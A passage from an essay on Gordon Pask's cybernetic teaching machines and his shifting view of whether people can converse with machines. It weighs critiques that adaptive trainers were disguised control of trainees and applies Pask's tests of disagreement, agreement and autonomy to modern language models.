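Later research has not supported sorting students this way. In 2008 Harold Pashler and three other psychologists reviewed the research on learning styles in general. They looked for experiments that assigned students to teaching methods at random and gave everyone the same test. To support matching, an experiment had to show that different types of student did best with different methods. Pask's table has that pattern, but the reviewers found very few studies with a suitable design, and several of those contradicted the idea. They concluded that there was no adequate evidence for using learning-style assessments in general education. The review doesn't refute Pask's experiments, which concern two particular strategies and specially written texts, but it makes a general rule of matching hard to defend.

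Another of Pask's comparisons has more bearing on who was in control. Students learned probability theory on CASTE under three conditions. The ten who learned freely averaged 52 per cent on a later test, and the eight who followed a fixed strategy matched to their own averaged 61 per cent. Another ten, for whom CASTE recommended steps that kept their uncertainty within limits, averaged 96 per cent. Students therefore did best on average when the machine guided them continuously. The free learners' scores varied widely, however, so some of them probably did well without such guidance.

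### Control by gentler means

Critics can use these results to argue that Pask had found a more pleasant and effective form of control rather than replacing control with conversation. An exercise that gets slightly harder whenever a trainee improves is more difficult to refuse than an order, which the trainee can recognise as one. Some of Pask's descriptions support this argument. He wrote that Musicolour was designed to "entrain the performer", and in 1961 he and his colleagues reported "an almost hypnotic relationship" between trainees and their teaching machines.

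The critics also point to his military funding. The United States Air Force sponsored the 1967 paper on teaching as control, in which Pask listed military skills among those his machines had taught. The Army Research Institute in the United States and the Admiralty Research Establishment in Britain later supported his work. *An Examination and Confirmation of a Macro Theory* thanks Joseph Zeidner, the Army institute's technical director, for supporting Pask's work "for its own sake", which suggests that not every sponsor wanted a particular device. Funding is also poor evidence of how a machine interacts with its user, since SAKI had a fixed standard but was not a weapon. But armed forces need people trained to a standard that the trainees have not chosen, and adaptive trainers met that need well.

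The most notorious evidence is a diagram from the cybernetics committee that Pask led for the Fun Palace. Stanley Mathews, a historian of the project, describes it as showing "unmodified people" going in and "modified people" coming out. The wording makes visitors sound like raw material, but any school or theatre also hopes to change people a little. It matters more whether visitors could in turn modify the Fun Palace. Pask's plans for a cybernetic theatre in the same period would have let the audience steer the plot. The Fun Palace was never built, so there is no record to show how much influence its visitors would have had.

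Pask's supporters can reply that the person changed each of these machines as well, which did not happen with Skinner's machine. Musicians trained Musicolour, each trainee gave SAKI a different set of stored charges, and visitors redirected the mobiles.

To answer the critics' charge, Pask's supporters would have to show that the person could change the goal as well as the machine's behaviour. Mutual influence is not enough. An angler lets out line when a fish pulls and winds it in when the fish tires, so each changes what the other does, but the angler's purpose determines how the contest should end. Musicolour comes closest to meeting this test because it had no required result. CASTE let the person choose among goals that experts had mapped, and SAKI allowed no choice of goal.

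Someone who wants to work as a punch operator has good reason to welcome a machine that helps them reach the required speed, so SAKI need not be sinister. The charge of disguised control is much stronger when the trainee's goal differs from the machine's, as it did for those who made mistakes on purpose. Their machine could not register that they wanted something else, so it gave them easier exercises.

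## Whether a machine can itself be a partner

Pask gave two very different answers to this question. In a 1972 footnote, he wrote that certain interactions between people and machines count as conversations, a claim he called "at first sight outrageous". In 1980, he said that the idea of conversing with a teaching machine was "utter nonsense", and that conversation takes place "through (not with) machines".

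Readers who know only Pask's earlier answer tend to treat it as his settled view. Clark (2023), in a blog post on Pask's work in education, says that Pask differed from Skinner in seeing machines as "things we converse with, rather than use as tools". This fairly summarizes Pask's view in 1972, but he rejected almost the same words in 1980.

Even Pask's 1972 claim was narrow. He probably had in mind systems like his adaptive metasystem. He was not praising the computers that schools were starting to use, since in September of that year he published "Anti-Hodmanship", which SysCoI's *gordon pask pdfs other resources from the pangaro archive* (2018) lists as a critique of computer-aided instruction.

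Pask's doubts were evident by 1976, when he put "participant" in quotation marks when describing the machine's part in a lesson. That year he also wrote an introduction to a chapter of *Soft Architecture Machines*, by the architect Nicholas Negroponte. In it he treated intelligence as something an outside observer ascribes to a conversation, provided the participants show that they understand each other. By this account, nobody can determine whether a machine is intelligent by examining the machine alone.

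Pask made the denial in "The Limits of Togetherness", a keynote address to the 1980 world congress of the International Federation for Information Processing, held in Tokyo and Melbourne. The change is partly one of vocabulary. In 1972 he used "machine" as most people do, for any built device, which would include an artefact that could converse. By 1980 he had given the word a much narrower formal sense, and he wrote that artefacts that could converse are "not, formally speaking, machines".

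Vocabulary does not explain all of the difference, though. In 1967 Pask counted a trainee's exchange with the adaptive metasystem, a teaching machine with a fixed goal, as a conversation. If conversing with a teaching machine is nonsense, he was wrong to count that exchange as one.

### The argument of 1980

Pask's reasoning can be set out as six claims:

1. A machine, in the formal sense, is hardware that its builders constrain to act as a single computer.
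2. A user can call such a machine broken but cannot disagree with it.
3. Conversation needs participants who can disagree, which means that each must be autonomous.
4. A system is autonomous if it has organisational closure, meaning that its processes keep reproducing the system itself.
5. A machine in the formal sense is not autonomous, so nobody can converse with it.
6. Organisational closure does not depend on material, so an artefact free of the constraint might be able to converse.

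A satellite navigation device makes the claim about disagreement easier to judge. Suppose the device shows a route along the motorway and the driver turns off towards the coast. The device calculates a new route from the car's position. The two have not disagreed, because the device has no view about motorways to defend or give up. If the new route ends in a river, the driver will say that the map is wrong and complain to the company. A passenger who wanted the motorway would have asked why they were leaving it, and the two could have argued.

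An obvious objection is that this argument makes Pask's conclusion true by definition. Defining a machine as something nobody can disagree with guarantees that nobody converses with machines, but it teaches us nothing about any actual device. I think the objection is right about the slogan "through (not with) machines" taken alone.

 The claims about autonomy are harder to dismiss, because they give a reason why some artefacts fall under the definition and others might not.

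### Organisational closure

The idea of organisational closure comes from the biologists Maturana and Francisco Varela. A living cell's chemical reactions produce its membrane, and the membrane holds in the chemicals those reactions need. A boiler regulator does not maintain itself in this way, because a factory makes its parts and a fitter replaces them when they wear out.

Pask applied the idea to thinking. In 1977 he gave a paper called "Organisational Closure of Potentially Conscious Systems" at a NATO congress in New York State and again at a conference in San Francisco. For him a concept is a procedure, and a mind keeps its concepts by repeatedly rebuilding them from one another. Consider a pupil who understands distance *d*, speed *s* and time *t*:

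*d* = *st*, *s* = *d*/*t*, *t* = *d*/*s*

Someone who forgets what speed is can recover it from distance and time, using the formulas that relate the three. A card printed with the same formulas also defines each quantity in terms of the others, but it can't rebuild a missing one, because closure in Pask's sense requires a process that keeps running.

This helps to explain why Pask tied disagreement to autonomy. Suppose a teacher says that a car covering 120 kilometres in two hours is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour. The pupil can object because she can work out the speed herself and show that it is 60. A pupil who has only memorised the teacher's answers can repeat or discard this one, but has no grounds for disputing it.

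Disagreement requires more than closure, since a cell has closure but cannot disagree. A participant must also be what Pask in 1969 called language-oriented, able to state its goals and to consider other people's.

Some of Pask's practical work supported his claim that material is unimportant. Bird and Di Paolo describe how he grew a sensor in a dish of metal salts in the 1950s. He passed a current between electrodes in a solution of ferrous sulphate, and fine threads of iron formed. The threads conducted better than the liquid, so current flowed along them and they grew, while the acid in the dish dissolved threads that carried too little current. Pask supplied more current when the threads' electrical response varied with a sound. After about half a day, the threads responded differently to tones of 50 and 100 cycles per second.

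Nobody had designed the shape of this "ear", and it lasted only as long as new iron replaced what the acid removed. In that respect it was more like the cell than the boiler regulator, although Pask still controlled the current. It is good evidence that adaptive hardware need not be electronic, but not that an artefact can hold a conversation, because the threads could not communicate anything about the tones.

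### The process that thinks and the hardware that runs it

Pask used two terms to describe participants without assuming that each has one body. An M-individual, or mechanical individual, is a body or piece of hardware that can run processes. A P-individual, or psychological individual, is an organised process of thinking that an M-individual runs. The participants in a conversation are P-individuals.

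P-individuals and bodies need not match one to one. Someone who plays both sides of a chess game has one brain, but it runs two points of view as long as the player honestly tries to win from each side. Conversely, a committee that has worked together for years may reason in a way that none of its members would alone, and Pask could count that way of reasoning as one P-individual spread over several bodies.

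In 1976 Pask said that a student working alone at a CASTE terminal "talks to himself". One of the student's points of view proposes an explanation and another checks it, while the equipment keeps them to the subject and records what they agree on. The people who drew the map of topics also contribute, although they are absent. So a conversation can take place through the terminal even if the terminal is not a party to it.

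In Pask's terms, a computer is an M-individual, as a brain is, so being made of silicon rather than cells does not rule it out as a partner. Whether it can be one depends on whether it runs a P-individual of its own.

### Populations of processors

Pask thought that a population of processors might be a conversational partner if they worked at the same time and partly in conflict. In a single computer, the designer settles in advance which instruction comes next, so a clash between two instructions is a fault. In a population, two processors can reach incompatible results while both are working properly. A user who prefers one result is then taking a side in a dispute rather than reporting a fault.

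Conflict by itself is a weak requirement. A heater set to 22 degrees and an air conditioner set to 18 in the same room are concurrent and in conflict, but neither can take over any part of what the other does. Eucrates, which Pask built in the 1950s, raises a similar difficulty. It simulated a lesson, with one part acting as teacher and another as pupil. Each part affected the other, but neither could question the lesson. To meet Pask's test of agreement, the members of a population would have to resolve at least some of their conflicts by exchanging procedures.

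Pask put conflict to practical use in THOUGHTSTICKER, a system whose first version dates from about 1976. Users entered topics and how each could be derived from others, and the system displayed new arrangements of the material as they worked. It was built to detect statements that would make two different topics indistinguishable. Suppose one user enters that a circle comes from a cylinder and a saw cut, and another enters the same derivation for an ellipse. The system cannot tell the two shapes apart, so the users must add a distinction, such as the angle of the cut.

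Agreement was the main measure of a student's success on this system. But it was the users who supplied the distinction and understood why it mattered. THOUGHTSTICKER therefore fits the 1980 formula well. It was not a partner, but it was useful because it made a disagreement between people visible and gave them a reason to settle it. *Gordon Pask's Conversation Theory and Interaction of Actors Theory* likewise treats machines as mediating learning, and extends the approach to ThoughtShuffler, a search interface from the 2010s.

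Pask's simulated space mission goes further, because in it human commanders share tactics with their vehicles. This could mean that a commander works out a tactic and a vehicle carries it out unaided. One P-individual, the commander's way of thinking, would then run on two M-individuals, the commander and the vehicle. That is still a form of command, though a sophisticated one. To be a participant in its own right, the vehicle would have to contribute a tactic that the commander had not supplied, and the commander would have to be able to adopt part of it. A vehicle whose tactic conflicted with the commander's, and which could show why its own was better, would be a much stronger candidate than anything Pask had built for a classroom.

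### Why not simulate the population?

A single computer can imitate many processors by running a little of each in turn. If a population of processors can converse, and one computer can do whatever the population does, then it seems a machine in the formal sense can converse after all.

Pask answered that simulating a process is not the same as fully executing it. The difference cannot lie in the results. Take two processors that each carry out three steps. If the steps happen one at a time, their possible orders number

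6! / (3! × 3!) = 20

and with ten steps each the figure is 184,756. A single computer can follow any one of these orders, and it can choose among them at random if the real processors keep no common time. An observer who sees only the results could not tell the imitation from the population.

His answer is more convincing as a claim about independence. In the simulation, one program holds the state of every imitated processor and controls which one runs next. Pask drew on Carl Adam Petri, a German mathematician who studied processes that run without a shared clock. Information passes between two such processes when they temporarily become dependent on each other, as two people do when one waits for the other to finish a sentence. Imitated processors depend on the same program from the start, so on this view they never have the independence that conversation requires.

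The philosopher John Searle similarly observed in "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980) that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet. But a simulated addition still produces the sum. Conversation seems more like addition than rain under Pask's test, which depends on what each party can do afterwards. If an imitated B explains how to slice a cylinder and A can then cut a circle unaided, A has learned the method, regardless of the process that produced the explanation.

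Pask's account of P-individuals makes his position look even more awkward. He allowed that one brain can run two participants that depend on the same neurons, so it is unclear why one computer could not also run two. His best available answer is that a brain is itself a population, with billions of cells active at once and no central program ordering them. That answer is consistent, but it makes his whole case depend on the claim that a shared schedule destroys autonomy. Pask asserted this claim more than he demonstrated it, and the test with the compass and the cylinder does not require it.

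### Language models

Language models have brought Pask new readers. In a 2024 paper hosted by Ljudmila, a Slovenian association, the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio applies two ideas from Pask to ChatGPT and similar systems. One is Pask's approach to black boxes, in which people learn about a system by interacting with it, and the other is his distinction between communication and conversation. Salvaggio finds Pask's work prescient because it challenges the myths about these models. He presents Pask's "maverick machines" as prototypes that opened up new ways of designing, and as an origin story for today's creative technologists. Clark also connects Pask with language models and says Pask's theories of learning through conversation have brought him back into focus.

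Pask died in 1996, so any verdict that applies his criterion to language models is an interpretation. These models raise a problem for his definition of a machine. A large model may run on many chips, but engineers keep the chips in step so that they act as one computer, which makes the model a machine by his definition. Yet when users think a model's answer is wrong, they do more than call the model broken. They object, the model produces reasons for the answer or withdraws it, and sometimes the users find that they were mistaken. Pask assumed that hardware acting as a single computer leaves no room for disagreement, but these exchanges appear to be disagreements with such hardware.

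The 1980 claim could be defended by saying that the user is disagreeing, through the model, with the people who wrote its training text, just as the student at the CASTE terminal was dealing partly with the people who had drawn the map. This works poorly as an account of conversation, though, because those writers never hear the objection and adopt nothing from the user. If the developers later train a new model on the exchange, the user influences that next version, much as pupils' errors led Skinner to revise his frames.

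The model does better on the test of agreement if we treat it as a party to the conversation. A user who knows only the compass can ask how to get a circle from a cylinder, follow the explanation and make the cut. The user can also describe an unfamiliar method of their own, and the model can apply it to a new case later in the same session. Each side has then carried out part of the other's procedure, as far as anyone can judge from performance.

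Autonomy is the harder requirement. A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens, and it chooses each one on the basis of those before it:

*x*ₙ₊₁ ~ *p*(*x* | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)

Each token therefore helps produce the next. This process is circular in a sense, but it reproduces a text and leaves the model's settings unchanged. The developers made those settings and can replace them, and the process stops when the exchange ends. A model that keeps notes between sessions and revises them comes somewhat closer to Pask's idea, since its earlier conclusions help shape its later ones. A group of such models, working at the same time and able to persuade one another, looks more like the population he described in 1980. However, they may all be copies with identical settings, and Pask wanted participants who remain distinct.
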